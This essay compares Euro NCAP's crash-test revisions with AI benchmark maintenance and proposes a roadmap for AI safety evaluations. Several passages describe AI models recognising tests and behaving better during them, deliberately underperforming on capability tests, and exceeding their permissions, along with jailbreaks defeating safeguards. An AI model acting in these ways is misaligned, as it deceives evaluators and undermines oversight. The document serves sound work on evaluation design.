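The 2012 pedestrian threshold comes closest to testing whether a deadline affects carmakers, because van Ratingen had published it in 2008 and Euro NCAP's results list each car's scores. Eight of the 20 five-star entries in 2010 already met the threshold, but none of the cars in the August 2011 group did. In 2012, 26 of 36 vehicles met it and got five stars. If falling costs alone had driven the improvement, scores would probably have risen more smoothly, so the deadline seems to have influenced when carmakers acted.

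Selective testing could have produced part of the jump, since companies with weak pedestrian scores had good reason to get their cars rated in 2011. Van Ratingen and colleagues also say an extensive review of the protocols made the engineering goals more attainable, so some of the higher scores may reflect an easier test. Nobody knows what would have happened without advance notice. Carmakers might have improved later because they had no time to prepare, or earlier because they could not safely wait until 2012.

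Researchers could compare the same car models in Europe and in a market where neither the law nor the local rating rewarded the equipment, to see whether the European versions got it first. Australia would no longer work as the comparison market because ANCAP now uses the same protocols as Euro NCAP. The study would measure the effect of the whole rating, including its announcement, so it could not isolate the value of early notice.

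Euro NCAP could isolate it with an experiment. It could prepare 30 new braking situations of similar difficulty and divide them at random into three groups of ten. It would announce one group three years ahead and another three months ahead, and keep the third secret and outside the rating. The laboratories would run all 30 on cars designed before the first announcement and again on cars launched after the tests took effect. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the percentage of collisions avoided:

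| Situations | Older cars | Newer cars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced three years ahead | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Announced three months ahead | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Never announced | 40 | 55 | 15 |

Here, three years' notice would have added 17 points more than three months' notice, but only in the situations that carmakers knew about. The cars would have improved by 15 points in the secret situations, so more than half of the headline gain would have come from preparing for the test. If the cars had improved by 33 points in the secret situations, early notice would have led carmakers to build systems that work more generally.

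Even in this experiment, the 15 points might include a benefit of the announcement as well as progress that would have happened anyway, because work on the announced situations can also improve braking in the secret ones. To separate the two, the laboratories would need to test cars in the same situations from makers that do not sell in Europe and have no reason to follow Euro NCAP's plans.

A smaller version would cost much less. Palao and colleagues have already tested four cars from before the 2026 scheme under altered conditions. Euro NCAP could repeat those tests on those cars' successors, including any conditions it left off the published list, and compare the gains.

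## How tests of AI models are revised now, and where cars are a poor guide

Organisations that test AI models also have to replace tests that have become too easy, but they usually do so without a timetable and much more often than every three years. A typical test, or benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks. The tester scores each model's answers and compares the models. The set might contain mathematics problems, programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, or requests for help with a crime, which the model should refuse.

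### Who gives dates and who waits for saturation

European rules on AI set some fixed deadlines for review. Developers can sign the general-purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may also update it when the technology or the risks change. According to the law firm Kennedys, companies that sign undertake to assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to doubt that the framework is still adequate. They also run lighter evaluations at trigger points in the model's life.

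Developers can learn from these dates when someone will review the rules, but not which test will become harder or what score they will need. Euro NCAP's Rating Review gives carmakers both of those details.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the engineering consortium MLCommons, has given more notice of its content. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) described an early version with tests for 7 of 13 hazard categories and announced plans for version 1.0. That version came out in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts in 12 categories. In February 2025 MLCommons added French and called the release the first of several that year (MLCommons, 2025). MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists content for a future release, including finer categories for prompts about suicide.

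MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between models, rather than on a schedule. It argues that replacement cannot wait for "calendar cycles". It will apply item response theory, a method used in school and medical exams to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. With these estimates, it can replace a prompt with a reserve one without changing the difficulty of the whole test.

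Euro NCAP revises its tests mainly to raise the standard for five stars. MLCommons wants to replace prompts so that a grade keeps its meaning. Developers need much less notice of new prompts, because they do not have to build anything new in response.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also revised its main test when models came close to the top of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged the need for longer tasks but set no date for adding them.

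| What changes | When |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Review at least every two years |
| Safety framework of a company that signed the Code | Assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
| AILuminate's content | New versions, some announced in advance |
| AILuminate's individual prompts | When measurements show that they have stopped working |
| METR's set of tasks | When models come close to the top |

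### How long a test lasts

METR's test shows how quickly a revision can become outdated. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then gives a model tools, runs it six times on every task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its time horizon depends on a handful of very long ones.

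METR published the first version in March 2025. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and mostly estimated the times for the rest. By the end of February it was calling the enlarged set nearly saturated.

The results had become very uncertain by then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the results of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. In May, a little over three months after enlarging its task set, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It released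 an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Newsroom America puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete at four months. At that rate, task length would double nine times in a three-year cycle, a 512-fold increase. A test that could only just measure a 12-hour horizon at the start would need tasks of about 6,100 hours at the end, or three years of full-time work. Cotra describes a slower trend from 2019 to 2025, with a little less than two doublings a year. Even at that rate, the tasks might have to be more than 50 times as long after three years. Both figures assume that the trend continues, but a test on Euro NCAP's cycle would probably be saturated for most of the time it was in use.

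Other tests also have little room left to show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions meant to be easier for ordinary people than for models. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on it, and the test's makers have since struck out their statement that people did better than every model tested.

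*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 60 benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best model divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the models become impossible to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old.

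The count depends on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. If the best model scores 95 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 91, their formula gives a saturation index of 0.78, which they class as high. With the full number of questions, the index would be below 0.01, or very low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried using the full number, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same class. Their study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about exactly how many are saturated.

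### Right once or right every time

Models can nearly saturate a benchmark by one measure and still differ by another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The researchers wrote the prompts in groups of four close variants and ran each one repeatedly.

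The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Small error rates compound, so a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built the exam around questions that at least one of five models got wrong in May or June 2026. The results therefore overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They also show that one try per question can miss differences between models, much as Euro NCAP's standard braking tests missed differences that appeared when laboratories added a parked car or a few cones.

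Models that score high on tests can also do poorly at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index. Newsroom America reports a similar gap for OpenAI's models, which did worse on tasks set by OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks.

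METR has started to test work that a computer cannot mark automatically. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The newest models still came close to METR's standard, while models from a year earlier fell clearly short. Such tests may stay useful for longer, but people have to judge each answer. METR's account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

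### What a good score means

Designing a car to do well in a crash test often helps road users, because they and the carmaker both want a high score. Whether designing an AI model to do well on a test does any good depends on what the test measures.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Developers want high scores in mathematics or programming, but a high score for breaking into computers or designing a pathogen is a warning. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because the model has done the task. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it refused to try, had poor tools or ran out of time. METR therefore tries different tools on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and checks afterwards whether the test conditions held the model back.

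A developer that designs to such a test may only teach the model to fail the test's questions, and could do so without lying about any result. This would be like a carmaker moving a crash-test dummy's arm to lower its injury readings, except that the better-looking result would hide a danger instead of exaggerating a small improvement.

A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test to find out whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. An earlier model did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. GPT-6 Astra never did. The behaviour may well have improved, but the test can no longer show whether the next model is better still. OpenAI also trained the model and reported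 the result itself.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's defences hold when someone tries to get round them. It can be close to a behavioural test, as AILuminate shows. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that AILuminate mainly measures how readily a model gives hazardous answers to malicious or vulnerable users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts, which use specially written prompts to overcome a model's refusals.

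| Kind of test | Reassuring result | Likely effect of designing to it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Low score | Model fails or refuses the tested tasks | It may succeed with better tools or other wording |
| Behaviour | Few harmful actions | Model behaves well in situations like the test | It may behave differently in real use |
| Safeguards | Few successful attacks | Defences block the known attacks | Attackers can look for new ones |

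Safeguard tests are the most like crash tests, because a developer that blocks a known method of attack just to improve its grade still makes that attack harder to use.

However, the specialised AI models that judge answers in AILuminate are less dependable than a crash-test dummy. They can struggle with ambiguous or culturally specific prompts. MLCommons cites research by Messing that attributed 44 to 61 per cent of the measurement variation in safety evaluations to evaluators disagreeing about individual items. MLCommons plans to send difficult cases to human reviewers, because the boundary between a safe and an unsafe answer often matters most in those cases.

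### Models that recognise a test

METR wrote in early 2026 that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and deliberately behave better during the test. Behavioural tests can therefore seriously understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 20 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. The tester would measure a rate of 2 per cent, and running thousands more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20 per cent.

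In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for it and regulators could punish the company. An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without any engineer intending it, and its developer may not know it has done so.

METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it doubts whether they will be feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect from a model's internal activity or written reasoning whether the model is thinking about being tested. Companies could also track harmful behaviour in real use, which would give evaluators something like the accident records that Euro NCAP uses to check its ratings.

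Capability tests face a related risk, because a model could deliberately do badly. METR has improved the automated monitors that look for cheating and underperformance, and people review suspicious runs before METR publishes a result. A crumple zone cannot deliberately underperform, so Euro NCAP has never needed such a check for its crash tests.

### Questions that leak

Euro NCAP can publish a crash test in full because knowing the speed and the barrier does not make a car stronger. But a model that has seen a question and its answer during training can repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. MLCommons notes that many benchmarks publish their questions, and that even developers with a policy against training on these questions struggle to keep them out of huge training datasets. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming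 benchmark, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

The usual remedy is for evaluators to publish what kind of thing they test but keep test questions secret. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20 per cent of their prompts. Developers had no advance knowledge of the prompts in AILuminate's first full version and no access to the model that judged the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

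Private test questions become less secret with use, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs there. METR requires companies that host open models to keep no copy of its private tasks. MLCommons has agreements with developers that let it submit thousands of harmful-looking prompts without setting off their abuse detection, so the developers at least know when a test is taking place.

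Secret questions may not prevent saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private, too few to be conclusive. Developers can also improve at a type of question without seeing the exact ones. The median longevity score for 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100 on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks. AILuminate, which has private and reserve prompts, scored 75, but MLCommons still expects it to degrade.

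### Models without a showroom

Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer if the maker refuses to cooperate, but outsiders cannot buy an AI model that its developer uses only internally, even if the developer already relies on it for research. METR tests some unreleased models, but it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public.

In November 2026 METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's estimate as roughly a doubling of the pace of progress and regrets that Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment. Outside evaluators can learn a lot about unreleased work, but they depend on the company for access, and readers may not see all the evidence.

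Even public models can go untested. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A tester that skips one model may soon find that its latest result is for a version few people use.

A model can also become more capable after the test without being changed, if a user gives it a web browser, better programming tools or more time to work. AI testers have no obvious equivalent of Euro NCAP's standard-equipment rule, because the person trying to misuse a model chooses the tools. Testing the basic version may therefore be the least informative way to test for dangerous capabilities.

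### Should AI testers copy Euro NCAP?

The best argument for learning from Euro NCAP is that many of its problems would face any tester, whatever the product. An AI evaluator also needs companies' cooperation without letting them decide the pass mark. It has to choose which dangers to cover next, pay for new tests before the old ones stop being useful, and stop companies from advertising outdated results. According to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*, MLCommons launched AILuminate partly because companies that put AI in their products had no standardised way of evaluating it. Car buyers were in much the same position before 1997.

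Advance notice could also bring improvements that developers would otherwise postpone. If they knew that resistance to jailbreaks would count towards a grade in a year, they would have a reason to start work now. The evaluator could announce the type of attack but keep the prompts secret, so that developers could not pass merely by memorising answers. Lazear's model of hidden patrols also supports this combination. Similarly, a company that knows its model will have to give four correct answers in a row has to make the model more dependable, which benefits users whatever the company's motive.

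One could add to this argument that cars have become more like AI models. Euro NCAP now tests software that can change after the test. It also relies on companies' own data, and it varies test conditions so that carmakers cannot prepare for just one scenario. It has not solved all these problems, but AI evaluators could avoid some of its mistakes.

The first argument against copying Euro NCAP is the speed of AI progress. Carmakers had about 14 months between the first detailed protocols for 2026 and the start of the scheme. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows elevenfold in that time. An evaluator might specify a test in detail and find it saturated before it counted towards anything. This is a strong reason not to copy Euro NCAP's intervals, but a weaker one against announcing a category of danger or a required standard of consistency, which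 can stay relevant while the questions change. METR's experience also suggests that a timetable alone would not have been enough. METR said in January 2026 that it was working on longer tasks, but building a good task and finding out how long an expert takes to complete it can be slow.

A harder objection is that Euro NCAP could check its tests against records of real injuries, while no such records exist for the worst outcomes people fear from AI. Nobody should want to wait for them, so evaluators have to guess which test results predict a disaster. A roadmap could make a poor guess last longer, because companies would invest in meeting the planned tests and object when the evaluator changed them.

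AI models also face attackers who search for their weakest point, which cars in ordinary crashes do not. A car that protects its occupants in 95 per cent of serious crashes will save many lives. But if a model's safeguard blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how. A developer can earn a good average score by blocking common attacks, but that score is little guide to whether a determined attacker would succeed.

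Car buyers want safety for themselves, but a dangerous capability in an AI model mostly threatens people who did not buy the model. Customers may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Euro NCAP had a milder version of this problem with pedestrian safety, and responded by requiring a minimum pedestrian score for the five-star rating that buyers already cared about. An AI evaluator would need a rating that customers wanted for their own benefit, such as one that measures how dependable a model's answers are, before it could add a condition that mainly protects other people.

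## Drafting a published roadmap for AI evaluations

An evaluator who wants to announce AI tests in advance has few examples to follow. The closest is a road map from NIST, the American standards agency, which is starting to test AI models on secret data. The road map sets out four phases of growth for the programme, but no dates or pass marks (NIST, 2026). The White House has disclosed less about its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which it finalised in August 2026 without releasing the text, metrics or start date (Wang, 2026).

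Many people who build safety benchmarks do not plan revisions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One of them had intended to, but never found out whether anyone was using his benchmark. Five people cannot represent the field, but they described ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of time, money and feedback. An evaluator should budget for maintenance before promising a revision schedule.

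### Naming areas two years ahead

Euro NCAP's record supports naming a danger early and adding the details later, as it did with driver monitoring. AI evaluators should plan less far ahead than Euro NCAP does. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 64-fold in two years, so nobody in January 2027 can write a task that will be suitably hard in January 2029. But breaking into computer networks will probably still be a danger then, so the roadmap should define each area by its harm and leave the type of question open.

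New laws are one source of areas for the roadmap to test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes a safety benchmark that incorporates new regulations and generates new prompts as models advance. The roadmap should treat legal requirements as only the minimum, as Euro NCAP does.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmark makers also document the risks they leave out. A roadmap could add the reason for each omission, as Euro NCAP did when it explained that it could not reproduce fog reliably on a test track.

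Developers benefit most from early notice of safeguard tests, because they have to build the defences. For behavioural tests, they need to know the rule a model should follow, such as staying within its permissions, but not the situations in which the evaluator will test whether the model follows it. Notice of a dangerous-capability test gives a developer time to prepare protections in case the model has the capability.

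The evaluator can check its choice of areas against each year's serious incidents. If most of the incidents fall outside the named areas, the evaluator has chosen badly.

### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring thresholds. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. They recommend following the makers of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, who hide the content and publish the design. They cite a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, solved ten of ten old programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

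A roadmap has to depart from this advice and publish its thresholds, since developers cannot work towards a pass mark they do not know. Evaluators can also give developers sample questions. AILuminate has one set of practice prompts and a separate hidden set, and MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before including their models.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes or favouritism. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that a benchmark's creators could collude with a developer by choosing questions that suit the developer's models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing questions and models' answers wherever law and ethics allow, partly so that developers can remove known questions from their training data.

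The two positions are easier to reconcile if the evaluator releases questions when it retires them. Until then, an independent auditor could inspect the hidden set. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, and an auditor could check those records.

What the evaluator should hide depends on the kind of test:

| Kind of test | Publish in advance | Hold back | Sign of failure |
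|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Area, and the result that calls for stronger protection | Tasks and solutions | Model does worse on old tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty |
| Behaviour | Rule the model should follow | Situations and test dates | Model breaks the rule more often in real use |
| Safeguards | Main types of attack and the pass mark | Prompts and some variations | Model blocks listed attacks but not close variants |

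### A calendar for pass marks and a trigger for questions

An AI evaluator can schedule changes to the requirements that developers have to plan for, as Euro NCAP does, and replace test questions whenever they stop working.

Several existing proposals combine dates with triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer no credit for evaluation frequency because the developer appeared to test only before release. It recommended setting the frequency both by fixed periods and by growth in the effective computing power used for training. Another developer aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. The developer later replaced this rule with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares versions of developers' safety frameworks.

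The right interval also depends on the subject. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) suggests more frequent updates for subjects that change faster, such as weekly updates for questions about current events. It proposes that a small editorial board, including someone responsible for safety, handle the updates.

The evaluator has to define the trigger carefully. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a threshold of 80 per cent and found that models had passed it on 27 of 52 benchmarks, including nearly all those released before 2025. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it misses a test on which all the leading models are stuck at 60 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues call such a test stagnated and note that a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Before replacing a stagnated test, the evaluator should check it for faulty questions.

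The right response to high scores depends on the kind of test. If leading models succeed at nearly every task in a dangerous-capability test, developers need protections immediately, whether or not a harder test is ready. If the models pass every behavioural or safeguard test, the evaluator should add harder situations but keep some of the old ones, because a later model could fail them.

### Raising the pass mark in steps

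Euro NCAP publishes its thresholds in advance, while AILuminate's standard can rise without a scheduled date. Most of AILuminate's grades compare a model with a reference, which is the worse score of the two small, fairly open models with the fewest unsafe answers (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A model is "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times as high.

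If the reference rate is 4 per cent, a model that gives unsafe answers 3 per cent of the time is graded "Good". If better small models bring the reference rate down to 1 per cent, the same model becomes "Poor". This keeps the grades in line with current technology, but developers cannot plan for a standard that depends on what other companies release. Only the top grade has a fixed requirement, which is that at most 0.1 per cent of answers are unsafe.

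An evaluator could publish fixed steps and use a reference of this kind to check whether the steps are too easy. Euro NCAP's experience with the 2012 pedestrian threshold suggests that companies may not meet a later step early unless they gain something by doing so. The evaluator could therefore show each model's current grade alongside how it would do under the next threshold.

Lower requirements in the first year suit safeguard tests. For behavioural tests, the evaluator could publish results for a while before they count, as Euro NCAP is doing with simulated human bodies. Tests for dangerous capabilities should have no introductory period, because if a model can already help someone make a pathogen, lower requirements at first would leave the public exposed. For these tests, the roadmap should state which protections each result requires.

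The threshold is too low if nearly every model passes on the first day, and it may be too high if developers stop submitting models, although they may have other reasons to avoid publicity.

### Retiring tests and letting results expire

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete existing procedure for retiring a test. The evaluator assesses whether the test still works, then publishes a report and notifies users. Reasons to retire a test include saturation, leaked questions and wrong answers. In MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, other researchers found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined.

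The report would explain the decision to retire the benchmark, give a timetable, name a replacement and tell readers how to interpret old results. The benchmark's makers could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired tests for dangerous capabilities and require developers to update their documents by a deadline. The procedure has no numerical criteria for retirement, so an evaluator who adopts it has to add them.

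A test's weight can also fall automatically. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives each benchmark a weight that approaches zero as the leading models' scores converge. This works well for ranking models by ability, but in a safety rating it would remove the penalty for failing a basic test once other models passed it. Unlike Euro NCAP, an AI evaluator may have no law that covers what a retired test measured, so it should keep a short version of the test as a minimum requirement.

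The roadmap also needs rules for when results expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers often change their systems without giving outsiders early access to reassess the risks. It mentions stampr-AI, a project that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" from outside, as a way to tell when an assessment is out of date.

AI evaluation results should expire much sooner than car ratings, which last six to nine years. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability might stay valid for six months, or less if better tools appear. A finding that a model has the capability need not expire while anyone can still use that model, because later events cannot undo the demonstration. Results about a model's behaviour should expire when the developer retrains it or changes its standing instructions, and results about its safeguards should expire when someone finds an attack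 that gets past them.

AILuminate already requires developers to label results from old versions "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Developers must also identify untested configurations, and breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. An evaluator can judge whether its own expiry rule is working by counting the companies that still advertise expired results.

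### Changing the plan after an incident

An incident can reveal a danger that the roadmap does not cover. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the American voluntary framework, which covers models' hacking abilities, came out weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. San Joaquin and colleagues would also allow immediate notices about a critical flaw in a test, outside the regular schedule.

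The evaluator could start a new test at once and publish the findings, but wait 90 days before letting them affect grades. A demonstrated danger would still call for immediate protections. The new test would lapse unless the evaluator confirmed it at the next scheduled revision. This would prevent an emergency from leading to a permanent change that nobody had justified, as may have happened when Euro NCAP lowered its pedestrian requirement in 2020.

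Every change needs a public entry with a reason. *Silent Revision* found that one developer had made a commitment to outside evaluation discretionary without mentioning it in its list of changes. In another framework, one risk level originally applied if a model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. The later version dropped "can", so a model that nobody had yet used this way would no longer qualify. Small changes in wording can matter as much as a new threshold. If out-of-cycle changes outnumber scheduled ones, developers will have good reason to ignore the calendar.

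### Who decides, who pays and who gets access

An AI evaluator could ask developers whether a test works and how long a defence takes to build, but keep them out of votes on thresholds. It should also consult people who don't buy the models but are put at risk by them. The working group for the AILuminate benchmark was open to anyone and made design decisions by consensus, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public comment period. Several of them worked for companies whose models the benchmark tested, including Google and Meta. To check for undue influence, the evaluator could publish its draft thresholds and count how many it lowered after consultation.

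Today developers have much more control over AI testing than carmakers have over Euro NCAP. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes confidential contracts on access and the right to publish, which each company negotiates separately with its evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), but disputes over publishing findings soon followed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that researchers who probe models without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

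Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring their own evaluators. The fund would assign the evaluator and change it regularly, much as Euro NCAP limits how often a car make can use the same laboratory. The contract would be public and would give the developer time to correct errors and remove dangerous details, but no power to block a result. These rules matter most for dangerous-capability tests, because the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse and the developer has the most to lose from a high score.

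### An illustrative roadmap

The following schedule uses invented numbers. In January 2027 an evaluator names three areas for the next two years: help with cyberattacks, actions beyond a model's permissions, and resistance to jailbreaks. It publishes a new protocol every six months, and each one takes effect six months later. For the top safeguard grade, the share of attacks that may succeed falls in steps:

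| Date | What the evaluator publishes | What takes effect | Attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Areas, all four thresholds, protocol 1 | – | – |
| July 2027 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 1 | 10% |
| January 2028 | Protocol 3 | Protocol 2 | 5% |
| July 2028 | Protocol 4 | Protocol 3 | 2% |
| January 2029 | Areas for the next two years, protocol 5 | Protocol 4 | 1% |

Counting failures makes the size of each step clearer. Going from 98 to 99 per cent of attacks blocked is a rise of one percentage point, but the developer has to prevent half of the attacks that still succeed.

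The test also needs more attacks as the threshold tightens. Suppose that 2 per cent of attacks on a model succeed, each independently of the others. In a test of 100 attacks, the model would have a 40 per cent chance of meeting the final threshold by luck. With 1,000 attacks, its chance would be about 1 per cent.

Under a separate rule for capability tests, the evaluator has 60 days to replace a test once leading models score above 90 per cent on it. METR needed about ten months in 2026 to produce a harder set of tasks, so the evaluator could meet this deadline only if it already had a replacement in reserve.

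### Where the 90 per cent rule would have been late

SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix problems in real software, shows a weakness in this rule. OpenAI published the test in August 2024 and recommended another in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported that the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the previous six months, which would not have triggered the rule.

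At that pace, about one percentage point a month, the best score would have reached 90 per cent in late November 2026. The 60 days would have ended in late January 2027, eleven months after OpenAI gave up on the test. Faster progress would have shortened the delay, but the rule would still have taken effect after the test had lost its value.

The best score was well below 90 per cent partly because many tasks were faulty. OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16.4 per cent of the whole test, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score 83.6 per cent. To score much higher, it would have to guess what the faulty checks required or reproduce published solutions it had memorised.

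If the evaluator had known about these faults, it could have set the trigger at 90 per cent of the achievable score, or about 75.2 per cent. The best score in August 2025 was just below that. If it had kept rising at the same pace, it would have passed the trigger within weeks, and a replacement would have been due around November, three months before OpenAI's decision.

The evaluator would have learned of the faults only by checking the tasks that models failed. A six-month calendar starting in August 2024 would have scheduled reviews in February and August 2025, and either could have included this check. The rule should therefore add two triggers: leaked questions, and faults in more than, say, 5 per cent of tasks.

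Developers should not make this decision alone. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to call the test contaminated, since contamination can make rivals' models look better. OpenAI gave detailed evidence, but an independent evaluator could have reached the same conclusion without that conflict of interest.

### Objections to publishing a roadmap

Developers could use a published roadmap to work out which capabilities to hide. Van Ratingen told CarExpert that carmakers design for the star ratings because that is what their engineers are paid to deliver. An AI developer could likewise prepare for a dangerous-capability test by training its model to fail it.

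Developers already know that evaluators test for hacking and biological weapons, so naming these areas in a roadmap reveals little. Publishing the exact tasks and test dates would reveal much more. An evaluator could reserve a fifth of each test for situations outside the published description, and investigate any model that is strong in biology but unexpectedly weak at the dangerous tasks. Neither these measures nor a secret roadmap would stop models from recognising tests by themselves.

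Publishing a plan could also tie evaluators to outdated tests. They can reduce this risk by committing only to test areas, pass marks and notice periods, and reserving the right to replace questions at any time. A published pass mark would still be hard to change, which is a good reason not to set one more than two years ahead.

False assurance is the most serious objection. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues worried that safety benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety, and another saw them as part of companies' publicity. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which introduced the BenchRisk framework, grew out of a list of ways MLCommons' first safety benchmark could give this kind of false assurance.

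A model can pass a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to manipulate. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which automated changes raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. AILuminate still gives a single overall grade to help non-experts decide whether to buy or release a system.

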